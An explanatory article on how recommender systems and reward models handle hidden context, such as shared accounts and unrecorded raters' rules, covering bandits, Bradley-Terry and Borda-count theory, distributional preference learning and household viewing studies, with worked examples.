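# Hidden user goals in recommender systems and how reward models try to recover them without labels

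## One account, several goals

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Streaming services use recommenders to order films and songs, news sites to choose headlines, and social media platforms to fill feeds. Most recommenders use the past behaviour of an account and similar accounts to predict how that account will respond to each item, then rank the items by those predictions.

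An account often stands for more than one person, or for one person who wants different things at different times. Basilico (2021), who led the team behind Netflix's homepage algorithms, noted in *Trends in Recommendation & Personalization at Netflix* that people watch together, several people use one profile, and what a viewer wants changes with mood and company. Music services have the same difficulty. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer recalled that sleep music made up more than 30% of their listening, so their weekly recommendations filled up with quiet piano even though they played funk and dance music by day. Spotify's systems had treated every stream as evidence of the listener's taste. That assumption fails when people play music for a purpose such as sleep or exercise, play it for somebody else, or share an account.

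### What the system records

Explicit feedback consists of ratings and answers to questions. Implicit feedback is behaviour such as clicks, skips and viewing time, which is far more plentiful but harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone, and warned in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008) that such a system can only guess at people's motives. A purchase may be a gift, a television may be on while the viewer sleeps, and somebody who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

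According to a Netflix help page, the company's recommender uses viewing history, ratings, time of day, device, preferred languages and how long a member watched a title, along with facts about the titles and the habits of similar members. The company leaves out age and gender. The page also doesn't list who is in the room, which a television has no obvious way to detect.

Such missing facts are called hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines it as any information that affects people's feedback but does not reach the model that learns from it. The paper is about chatbots trained on human preferences, but one of its sources of hidden context, partial observability, fits the living room well, because the person can see something relevant to the choice that is not available to the system. In the paper's notation, an option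 *a* has a worth *u(a, z)*, where *z* is the hidden context. The system has no access to *z*, so it has to assign a single worth to *a* using data that *z* affected.

A reward function is a rule that scores how good each recommendation is, and the system tries to maximise that score. A platform can write one itself, for instance one that gives a point per click. A latent goal is what the user wants from the system, expressed as a reward function that nobody observes directly. One account may have several latent goals, and the operative goal is the one that governs the current session.

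The model of Hu and colleagues fits one score to all of this. It assigns one list of numbers to each account and one to each show, and it predicts preference by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It treats any viewing as a sign of liking, with a weight of 1 + 40*r*, where *r* is the number of times the account watched the show in full. A film that a parent watched once therefore gets a weight of 41, while a cartoon that a child watched twenty times gets 801. Hu and colleagues reasoned that a recurring event is more likely than a single one to reflect the user's opinion. That is sensible for one viewer, but when two people share an account, the higher weight may only reflect that one of them likes rewatching more than the other does.

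Other recommenders learn while they serve users, often as contextual bandits. A contextual bandit repeatedly sees a context, picks one action and observes feedback on that action only, so it doesn't learn how the user would have responded to the alternatives. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applies this design to a news page. In each round, the algorithm receives a description of the user and the available articles, picks one article, and collects a payoff of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts its rule for choosing. On a Yahoo dataset of more than 33 million events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored context.

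Basilico applied the same loop to the title at the top of the Netflix homepage. The context is the member and their history, the action is the video shown there, perhaps with a trailer, and the reward depends on whether the member plays it and enjoys it. A company can measure engagement, but Basilico acknowledged that it may align poorly with enjoyment.

In a contextual bandit, the context includes only what the system records. A child on the sofa changes the payoff but not the description the algorithm receives, so the best the algorithm can do is average over the situations with and without the child.

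### A viewer who is sometimes with a child

A hypothetical example shows how much value the averaging loses. A viewer watches alone in 70% of sessions and with a child in the other 30%. Alone, the viewer gets a value of 1.0 from a thriller, 0.6 from a documentary and 0.2 from a cartoon. With the child, the viewer gets −2.0 from the thriller, 0.6 from the documentary and 1.0 from the cartoon.

A system that cannot distinguish the two situations has to weight each value by how often the situation occurs:

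- thriller: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (−2.0) = 0.10
- documentary: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.60
- cartoon: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44

A system that doesn't know the context shows the documentary, which is not the best choice in either situation. A system that knew the context would show the thriller to the lone viewer and the cartoon when the child is there. It would earn 1.0 every time, up from an average of 0.60.

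The calculation depends on the system averaging by expected value, which not every learning method does. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on numerical values converges on the expected value. They also show that standard learning from pairwise comparisons ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of being preferred to the other options. This ranking can differ from the ranking by expected value.

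### Updating on a signal

The system can update the 30% estimate by treating the child's presence as a latent variable, a quantity in a statistical model that has to be inferred because nobody recorded it. The 30% is the prior, the probability before any evidence from the session. The posterior is the probability of each possible value of the latent variable after that evidence. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each value by the probability of the evidence given that value, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one.

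Suppose the viewer plays a cartoon trailer. This happens in 80% of sessions with the child and in 10% of sessions alone. The probability that the child is there becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

At that probability, the cartoon has an expected value of 0.82 and overtakes the documentary. If the viewer does not play the trailer, the probability that the child is watching falls to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09, and the thriller has the highest expected value.

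| | Alone | With the child | Expected value, no signal | Expected value, trailer played | Expected value, trailer not played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the child | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Thriller | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.10 | −1.32 | 0.74 |
| Documentary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cartoon | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

A system that follows the signal in both directions averages about 0.76 per session, which recovers roughly two fifths of the loss caused by the hidden context. It also makes a new mistake in 6% of all sessions, putting on a thriller while the child is in the room because nobody played the trailer.

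The best choice depends on *q*, the probability that the child is present. The thriller is worth 1 − 3*q*, the cartoon 0.2 + 0.8*q*, and the documentary 0.6 regardless of *q*. The thriller is therefore best when *q* is below about 0.13, the cartoon when *q* is above 0.50, and the documentary in between. The system should be about 87% sure that the child is absent before it recommends the thriller, but only 50% sure that the child is present before it recommends the cartoon, because showing a thriller to a child does much more harm than showing a cartoon to an adult.

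*Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) builds this kind of updating into a bandit. It treats the user's intent as a latent state that stays fixed for a session, and its algorithm recomputes the posterior after every observed reward. One version then draws a state at random according to the posterior and plays the best action for that state. On the viewer's account, this version would never show the documentary, which is best in neither state. Before any evidence, it would show the thriller 70% of the time and the cartoon 30%, for an average of only 0.20.

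For a single recommendation, the cartoon is plainly a worse choice than the documentary, but in a longer session it can be worth showing first for what the viewer's response reveals. The documentary is worth 0.6 in both situations, so the response to it can't show which one holds. A response to the cartoon could, because the cartoon is worth 0.2 in one situation and 1.0 in the other. If the system could read the value exactly off the response, opening with the cartoon would lose an average of 0.16 on the first recommendation, then gain 0.40 on every later one if the cartoon turned out to be worth 1.0. In practice, a recommender usually sees only a click or a viewing time and has to guess the value behind it.

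### Three unknowns

The example assumes the system is given the list of situations, the value of each title in each situation, and the user's habits with the trailer. A real recommender may lack any of these, and it helps to treat each gap as a separate problem.

A streaming service isn't told how many goals an account serves, and a goal that matters on Sunday mornings may hardly show in the data. Models of shared accounts have usually assumed a fixed number of hidden users per account, which *DisenReason* (2026) calls unrealistic. Its method starts from a summary of the whole account and extracts hidden users one at a time, using their similarity in meaning to decide when to stop. On four benchmark datasets, some real and some synthetic, it improved on earlier methods by up to 12.56% on a measure of how high the correct next item ranks among the top five. This improvement is useful to a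 service, but it is weaker evidence that the extracted users correspond to actual people, because a model can predict the next item better with groupings that match nobody in the household.

Hong and colleagues concentrate on inferring which goal is active now. They assume that the platform has already learned from past interactions what the possible latent states are (here, the user's goals) and what reward each action brings in each state, so only the current state is unknown. This assumption makes learning much faster. Regret is the gap between the reward from the best possible choices and the reward the algorithm actually gets. In an ordinary bandit, worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of actions, while in theirs it grows with the square root of the number of latent states, up to a logarithmic factor. The difference can be large because a catalogue may hold thousands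 of titles, while an account has perhaps a handful of goals. However, the guarantee weakens if the assumed rewards are wrong. The error adds a term to the regret bound that grows with every round, so a longer session does not make up for a bad description of the goals.

How much a signal reveals about the current goal depends on how often the viewer produces it under each goal. In the example, the trailer raised the probability to 0.77 only because a lone viewer rarely plays cartoon trailers. If this viewer loves animation and plays them in 40% of sessions alone, the same behaviour gives 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46, and the documentary remains the best choice. A system that kept the old figure of 10% would still estimate 0.77 and show the cartoon. The payoff rule in the news bandit of Li and colleagues does not account for these differences, since it counts every click as 1 regardless of who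 clicked or why.

The unknowns are hard to estimate separately. Knowing which sessions had a lone viewer would help in estimating how often lone viewers play cartoon trailers, but the trailer plays are part of the evidence for whether the viewer was alone.

### What "without labels" rules out

The direct way to separate the goals within one account is to ask the user. A label here means any record of which goal produced a piece of behaviour, or of how good a recommendation really was for the user. Separate profiles supply the first kind of label when people keep to them, and so does a button for marking activity. In February 2023 Spotify let listeners mark a playlist so that plays from it would count less in their recommendations. By that October more than 20 million people had used the option, and on average they were playing about 4% more recommended music than before. These are Spotify's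 own figures, and they cover only people who chose to use the option.

Spotify has since added more labels. According to TechRadar's *Parents, your Spotify account is about to be yours again*, it began letting users exclude single songs in October 2025, and on September 15, 2026 it started rolling out a switch that removes all children's and family music from an account's taste profile, including past plays. The switch solves much of the parent's problem without inferring who is listening. But because it labels the kind of music rather than the listener, a parent who likes songs from animated films loses them from the profile, and the ordinary pop a child plays still counts as the parent's taste.

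Unsupervised reward learning fits reward functions to behaviour without being given the true reward or a record of which goal produced which behaviour. It usually uses a mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of several sources and the source is not recorded. For the viewer's account, the sources are the two situations, and the mixture predicts a cartoon trailer in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of sessions.

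A single viewer with a steady 31% habit would produce the same figure, so it can't show on its own that the account has two sources of behaviour. The evidence for two sources has to come from which plays occur together. Suppose each session offers two cartoon trailers instead of one, and the two plays are independent within each situation. The account with two situations then plays both trailers in about 20% of sessions, compared with just under 10% for the single viewer. Sessions with the child form a cluster in the data, which a mixture model can detect even though no session is labelled.

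The arithmetic works only under certain assumptions. The situation must stay the same for the whole session, and within it one play must not make the next more likely. The method also needs a limit on the number of goals, or it could explain every session with a separate goal. To infer rewards from behaviour, it needs a rule for how people choose. Under a common rule, the odds of choosing one option over another depend exponentially on the difference in reward. The lone viewer, for whom the thriller is worth 0.4 more than the documentary, would then pick the thriller about 60% of the time. If people choose in some other way, the method recovers the wrong rewards even if the data are good.

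Even with correct assumptions, the data may not determine a single answer. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) caution that a full model of latent states and their rewards may not be identifiable, and may need a very large dataset if it is. Their algorithm instead starts from a list of the possible preference orders, one for each latent state, and needs no advance information about how much better one option is than another. This suits people who share a ranking but use rating scales differently. In their experiments, the algorithm performed about as well as methods with full knowledge of the rewards when the scales agreed, and better when they differed.

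For the viewer with the child, knowing the order of preference is not quite enough to decide what to show. If the thriller's value in the child's presence changes from −2.0 to −0.2, both rankings stay the same, but the thriller's expected value rises from 0.10 to 0.64. A system with no signal about whether the child is present should now show the thriller instead of the documentary.

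## Two labelling rules hidden in one dataset

Chatbot developers collect large numbers of comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Each comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much. The developer then fits a reward function to these picks. Raters may follow different rules, with one picking the more helpful answer and another the less harmful one. If the dataset doesn't record the rule behind each pick, the rule is hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward function measures when it is fitted to such data and gives each answer a single score. They then tested a remedy on a dataset with these two rules.

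### From comparisons to one score

Most developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each option *a* gets a score *s(a)*, and the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = e^*s(a)* / (e^*s(a)* + e^*s(b)*).

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being picked. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored option's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. When people disagree about two options, the model treats the disagreement as noise and moves the two scores closer together.

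Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the variation in choices by a hidden context *z* instead of noise. In a given context, the person picks whichever option has the higher worth *u(a, z)*, or picks at random if the two are equal. The recorded frequency of *a* over *b* is therefore how often the context makes *a* worth more. The model also covers ordinary mistakes, since *z* can include a random error in the person's judgement.

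An option's Borda count is the average of these frequencies over all the options, counting its comparison with itself as one half. The paper's main theorem is that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, apart from a small correction when training also penalises large scores. If an option's score were too low, the model would predict fewer wins for it than the data contain, and raising the score would improve the fit. Because predicted wins rise with the score, an option that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

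This identity long predates chatbots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. Its application to hidden context is newer. There, the theorem gives the rule by which a single score combines goals that the data do not distinguish.

### The viewer's Borda counts

The viewer who is with a child in 30% of sessions ranks the thriller first, the documentary second and the cartoon third when alone. With the child, the order reverses. Under this rule, the title that the viewer prefers when alone therefore wins 70% of the time in every pair.

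| | Against thriller | Against documentary | Against cartoon | Borda count | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Documentary | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cartoon | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The single score ranks the thriller first, although the thriller has the lowest expected value and does the most harm when the child is there. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.58 for the thriller, 0 for the documentary and −0.58 for the cartoon. They predict that the thriller beats the documentary 64% of the time and the cartoon 76% of the time, but the true figure is 70% for both. Their average is right, but each prediction is wrong because no single set of scores can reproduce these frequencies. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies when a Bradley-Terry model can represent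 a set of preferences.

Borda count gives the wrong result here because it replaces each value with a rank. When the child is present, the thriller ranks last and gets the same Borda score whether its value is −2.0 or −200. The single score therefore favours the thriller whenever the child is present in fewer than half of sessions, while expected value favours it only below about 13%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example with higher stakes. A college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The single score then ranks that information lower, which greatly harms the minority who need it. They also point out that ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can protect against harm, since a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

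The viewer's result depends on their choosing without error in each situation. Suppose instead that they follow the Bradley-Terry rule in each one, with the values as scores. Alone, they pick the thriller over the documentary only 60% of the time. With the child, they pick the documentary over the thriller 93% of the time, because the gap in value is so large. The size of a gap now affects the frequencies, and the Borda counts become 0.53 for the documentary, 0.49 for the cartoon and 0.48 for the thriller, the same order as the expected values. If every gap is multiplied by 2.5, the lone viewer picks the thriller over the documentary 73% of the time, and the thriller is narrowly first again. The more consistently people choose within each situation, the less we can infer from their comparisons about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

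Borda count can also go wrong when the majority and expected value agree. In a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, option *a* is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise. Option *b* is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 otherwise, and *c* is always worth 2. Option *a* has by far the highest expected value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. Yet its Borda count is 0.57, compared with 0.60 for *b*, because *b* beats *c* 90% of the time. Without *c* in the dataset, *a* would come first. A title's score can therefore depend on which other titles people compared it with. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one of the known faults that Bradley-Terry training inherits from Borda count is that it can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport, because somebody who wants *a* to beat *b* can help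 by claiming to prefer *c* to *b*.

### When comparisons are enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the fitted scores rank options by expected value. Each option's worth is its average plus a deviation caused by the hidden context. The deviations must have the same distribution for every option and be independent across options, and the difference between any two must have some chance of falling just above zero and some chance of falling just below it. Random errors of judgement that affect all titles equally would meet these conditions. The deviations caused by the child do not, because their distributions differ between titles: +0.9 and −2.1 for the thriller, −0.24 and +0.56 for the cartoon, and none for the documentary. They also aren't independent, since the same child causes all of them.

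*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda theorem to prove that a single score is also reliable for any pair that every hidden context ranks the same way. If the catalogue had a second documentary worth 0.5 in both situations, the single score would correctly put it below the first. The score can be wrong only for pairs on which the goals conflict, where the correct order depends on who is watching.

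Outside such cases, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover expected value from comparisons alone, however many it has. The proof uses two options and a hidden context that takes one of two values with equal probability. Option *a* is always worth 0. In one world, *b* is worth 3 or −1 depending on the context, for an average of 1. In the other world, *b* is worth 1 or −3, for an average of −1. In both worlds, people pick *b* exactly half the time. The data are identical, so any algorithm must give the same answer in both worlds, which is wrong in one of them.

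The viewer's account has the same ambiguity, because the frequencies in the table would be the same whether the thriller is worth −2.0 or −0.2 with the child. To tell the two cases apart, a system needs either an assumption about how people choose or another kind of data, such as numerical ratings.

### Learning a distribution for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible values instead of a single score. The range is meant to represent how the option's value varies with the hidden context, not uncertainty from having too little data, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

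They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each option a normal distribution with mean *μ(a)* and standard deviation *σ(a)*. When a person has preferred *a* to *b*, the training loss is

−log Φ( (*μ(a)* − *μ(b)*) / √(*σ(a)*² + *σ(b)*²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The fraction inside is the difference between the means divided by the combined spread, and Φ turns it into the probability that a value drawn for *a* exceeds a value drawn for *b*. The categorical version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced values, ten in the experiments, and gives each option a probability for each value. Its loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that *a*'s value exceeds *b*'s, with ties counted as one half. This version can represent an option that is very good in one context and very bad in another, while a normal distribution has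 only one peak.

Both versions lead to a measure of hidden context called *r*², by analogy with the statistic of that name in regression:

*r*² = (variance of the means across options) / (variance of the means across options + average variance within an option).

An *r*² near 1 means that differences between the options explain most of the variation in worth, and an *r*² near 0 means that hidden context does. For the viewer's three titles, the true values give an *r*² of about 0.06, because the means are fairly close together while the thriller's value changes by three points depending on whether the child is there.

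Given such ranges, a system can make a risk-averse choice by ranking the options by a low quantile. The experiments use the value that an option falls below only 1% of the time, which in the mean-and-variance version is the mean minus about 2.3 standard deviations. With the viewer's true values, this quantile is −2.0 for the thriller, 0.2 for the cartoon and 0.6 for the documentary, so the system plays the documentary. This is the best choice without further information, but the rule would make the same choice if the child were there in only 2% of sessions. The thriller would then be worth 0.94 on average, and the system would give up a good deal of enjoyment to avoid a rare harm.

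Both losses draw the values of *a* and *b* independently. This does not suit the living room, because the child cannot be absent for one title and present for the other within a single comparison. With the viewer's true values, the categorical model would predict that the thriller beats the cartoon 59.5% of the time, but the thriller wins 70% of the time in the data. Training would therefore move the model away from the true values to fit the data better.

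*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that when a model allows values to be correlated, pairwise comparisons can't determine its means and correlations, but choices of the best of three options can. A recommender that displays a row of titles already collects choices among several options, although factors such as the order of the row complicate this data.

### Tests on synthetic and chatbot data

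In the first test, options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option *a* of 0.8 or more is worth either 2*a* or nothing, with equal probability. Expected value therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. Borda count also rises, except at 0.8, where it drops by half. The top option, worth 1 on average, has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as an option that is always worth 0.45. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a standard model's scores closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. Distributional models showed a wide spread for the options above 0.8.

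The second test used HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers pooled the two halves without recording which half each comparison came from, and fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from 2023, to act as the reward model.

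In the original data, raters applying the harmlessness rule had mostly seen requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so models trained on the pooled data could infer the rule from the request. To hide the rule better, the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite rule. When GPT-3.5 applied the same rule as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. In a recommender, the time of day might reveal much of the information the system needs about the child, as the request did here for the rule.

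The spread did reflect the mixture, since *r*² fell in both versions when the rules were mixed. In the mean-and-variance version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A value of 0.53 came from two rules in one version and a single rule in the other, so a developer who calculates one *r*² for an unfamiliar dataset has no fixed threshold to compare it with. The clearest baseline is the same measure on data with one rule, but selecting such data requires the missing labels.

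To see whether the conflict affected decisions, the researchers used 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to requests that set helpfulness against harmlessness. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher. Separately, they measured how often its scores matched human raters' choices of the more helpful of two ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
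|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All of the improvement comes from using the low quantile. Without it, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. The categorical model with the low quantile preferred the harmful answer on about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and lost two percentage points of helpfulness accuracy. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer on 7 pairs, but its 49.5% accuracy on helpfulness is no better than guessing.

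The test set is small, and the researchers only scored existing answers; they did not train a chatbot on the new rewards. The low quantile also had an advantage here because one of the two rules was about avoiding harm. When the rules disagreed about an answer, it was usually the harmful one, so penalising disagreement usually lowered the harmful answer's score. With two equally important goals, such as funk by day and piano at night, the same penalty would favour music that is tolerable at both times.

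Distributional preference learning can flag the thriller as a title whose value varies widely, but it doesn't estimate whether the child is there tonight. It gives each title a range of values, which stays the same from session to session unless the system supplies new information about the context. Working out which goal applies requires evidence about the particular person or session. Models with a latent variable for each person try to use such evidence.

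### Fixing the scale with anchors

The mean-and-variance version also cannot determine its means and variances from comparisons alone, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

These two changes do little damage by themselves, because they leave *r*² and the ranking by low quantile unchanged. But the ambiguity can go further. With the viewer's three titles, the model has six numbers to find. Fixing the zero point and the scale leaves four, and three titles supply only three frequencies. Fang and colleagues found a related problem in real datasets, which have far more options. In a mean-and-variance model trained only on comparisons, the estimated means and standard deviations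 were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information beyond the means.

Their solution is to add anchors. An anchor is a signal whose meaning the designers take as known and use to fix the meaning of the others. Each answer gets two extra labels, one for whether its worth reaches a low threshold *τ*₁ and one for whether it reaches a high threshold *τ*₂. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the standard normal scores that correspond to the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds, then

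*σ* = (*τ*₂ − *τ*₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *μ* = *τ*₁ + *σz*₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer reaches the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Then *z*₁ is about 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both about 1. If the answer reached the first threshold 98% of the time, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would fall to about 0.5. The two probabilities therefore determine the mean and standard deviation for every answer. Training then minimises the comparison loss plus a weighted loss for predicting whether each answer falls below, between or above the thresholds.

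In simulations where Fang and colleagues knew the true means and spreads, the model with anchors recovered both, and it still outperformed the version without anchors after they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels. Results on real data were less consistent. They trained reward models on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. With training data from MultiPref, accuracy rose from 78.3% without anchors to between 80.7% and 83.1% with them, depending on the source of the anchor labels. With data from HelpSteer2, accuracy was 88.2% without anchors and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the MultiPref models scored 60.9% without anchors and between 60.5% and 61.3% with them. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers, ranking by lower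 quantiles again improved the picks, as judged by a separate reward model.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from a better estimate of the spread, because some of it may be knowledge passed on from the AI systems that supplied the anchor labels. These were an existing reward model and two language models acting as judges, which on their own scored 93.1%, 86.1% and 81.7% on RewardBench. In the theory, anchor labels reflect the same varying human judgement as the comparisons, but a single rating from a fixed scorer carries no information about how much people disagree over an answer.

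For a household, anchors would mean occasionally asking the viewer whether a title was acceptable and whether it was excellent. These answers are labels of recommendation quality, so the method no longer learns entirely without labels. It also assumes a normal distribution, which fits the thriller badly. With thresholds at 0 and 0.8, the thriller reaches both in the 70% of sessions when the viewer is alone and neither in the rest. Then *z*₁ equals *z*₂, and the formula for the spread divides by zero. A categorical model avoids this problem, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains one with similar coarse quality labels.

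### Keeping several reward functions

Even a perfect distribution for each title would not show how the values of different titles vary together. Suppose two films are each worth 1 in half of sessions and 0 in the other half. A double bill is worth either 2 or 0 if the films are good in the same sessions, but always 1 if they are good in opposite sessions, even though each film's distribution is the same in both cases.

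*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to distributional preference learning and proposes keeping a set of complete reward functions instead, ideally including one for each hidden group. The method looks for reward functions that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate gets all the same comparisons right and at least one more. It starts with random candidates and puts the comparisons in a random order. It discards every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on, ignoring any comparison that all the remaining candidates fail. The survivor joins the next generation. The method repeats this selection with new random orders, makes small random changes to the survivors, and starts again. When two comparisons contradict each other, the earlier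 one prevails, so different orders tend to favour different groups.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best for any group, as the viewer's account shows. The two situations together produce every possible comparison of the three titles in both directions. All six orderings of the titles are therefore Pareto-optimal, though the viewer only ever holds two of them. For example, ranking the documentary first, the thriller second and the cartoon third satisfies some comparisons from each situation but does not match the viewer's ordering in either.

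In the 2024 experiments, the method recovered both groups' reward functions in the synthetic test with the jump at 0.8, while an older Bayesian method based on the Bradley-Terry model recovered only one. The researchers matched reward functions to groups using comparisons known to come from each group, equal to 2% of the training data. On the chatbot comparisons, the method scored the harmful answer higher on 17.6% of test pairs when it used its average reward, compared with 32.1% for the categorical model without its low quantile. When the method used the 10th percentile across its set of reward functions, the rate was 15.0%, compared with 13.4% for the categorical model with its low quantile. Helpfulness accuracy was about 66% throughout.

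The set of reward functions gives the system a better-defined task than a range of values does. It would have to decide which of a few complete rankings applies to the viewer tonight, and a handful of choices from the session could help it do so. This works only if the dataset keeps some sign of which choices came from the same person or session, since without it the evidence for the operative goal is lost.

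## A television shared by a household

A viewing history records plays in order, so a system can usually infer which choices belong to the same evening, but not who was watching. The missing information matters only if people's choices depend on who they are watching with.

### How company changes viewing

The audience-measurement company Nielsen runs a panel of US homes with meters that log both the programme and the people watching it. Chaney, Gartrell and colleagues (2014), in *A Large-scale Exploration of Group Viewing Patterns*, analysed the panel's records for June 2012. They counted a viewing only if the person watched at least half of the programme, which left about 1.09 million viewings by 50,200 people. About a quarter were group viewings, in which at least two members of a household watched the same broadcast on the same day. This definition would also count two people watching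 in separate rooms. Around 80% of group viewings involved two people.

Chaney and colleagues compared the mix of genres that each person watched alone with the mix they watched in company. The mix changed most when adults and children watched together. Feature films made up a larger share of viewing in these mixed groups than among individuals or groups of one age. Adults watched less drama, fewer documentaries and more animation than usual, while children watched more drama and documentaries and less animation. They did not compromise equally on sport. Adults watched as much of it with children as they did with other adults, while children watched far more of it than they otherwise would.

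A parent and child watching together are a third audience, whose tastes the system can't simply infer from what either person watches alone. Chaney and colleagues tested three simple ways of combining individual tastes, scoring each by the probability that it ranked a programme the group watched above one the group didn't watch. Going by the keenest member scored 83.0%, averaging the members scored 82.6%, and going by the least keen scored 79.7%. The model of individual tastes that all three used scored 88.3% for people watching alone. Groups of mixed age and mixed gender were the hardest to predict.

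These scores measure what families watched, not how well it suited them. If a parent puts on a thriller against the child's wishes, it still counts as a group choice. The records also can't separate people's influence on each other from their tendency to watch with someone who shares their taste.

More recently, Nielsen found that 47% of US viewing took place with more than one person present, for both broadcast and internet-connected television. In 2017, it had found 48% for traditional television but only 34% for streaming. This suggests that streaming services now face shared viewing about as often as broadcasters do. Nielsen's definitions differ from those of Chaney and colleagues, so the apparent doubling of shared viewing since 2012 may not be real.

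### Splitting one history into several viewers

In *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012), Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues tried to identify the members of a household from star ratings alone. They described each film by a list of numbers learned from everybody's ratings, and assumed that each person's rating was a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant.

Suppose a number *x* describes each film, from 0 for one aimed at adults to 1 for one aimed at children. A parent might give 5 − 4*x* stars and a child 1 + 4*x*. On a graph, the household's ratings fall on two crossing lines. If both people rated the same range of films, a single line fitted to all the points would predict 3 stars for everything. With more numbers per film, the lines become planes in a higher-dimensional space. Finding these planes is called subspace clustering.

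One of their algorithms first assigns the ratings at random to two imaginary viewers. It then fits a line to each viewer's ratings, moves every rating to the viewer whose line predicts it better, and repeats these two steps. A five-star rating for a cartoon should end up with the child and a five-star rating for a thriller with the parent, but three stars for a film at *x* = 0.5 could come from either. The algorithm can recover only the grouping, not which viewer is the child.

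Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on 272 two-person households from a 2011 contest dataset. Each person had rated films separately, and the researchers merged each pair's ratings into one account. The algorithm divides the films between two unnamed viewers, who can be matched to the real people in whichever way scores higher, so even a useless split scores at least 50%. In 41% of the households, the algorithm assigned more than 59% of films correctly, a level that random splits reached less than 5% of the time. Its accuracy in the other households could have been due to chance.

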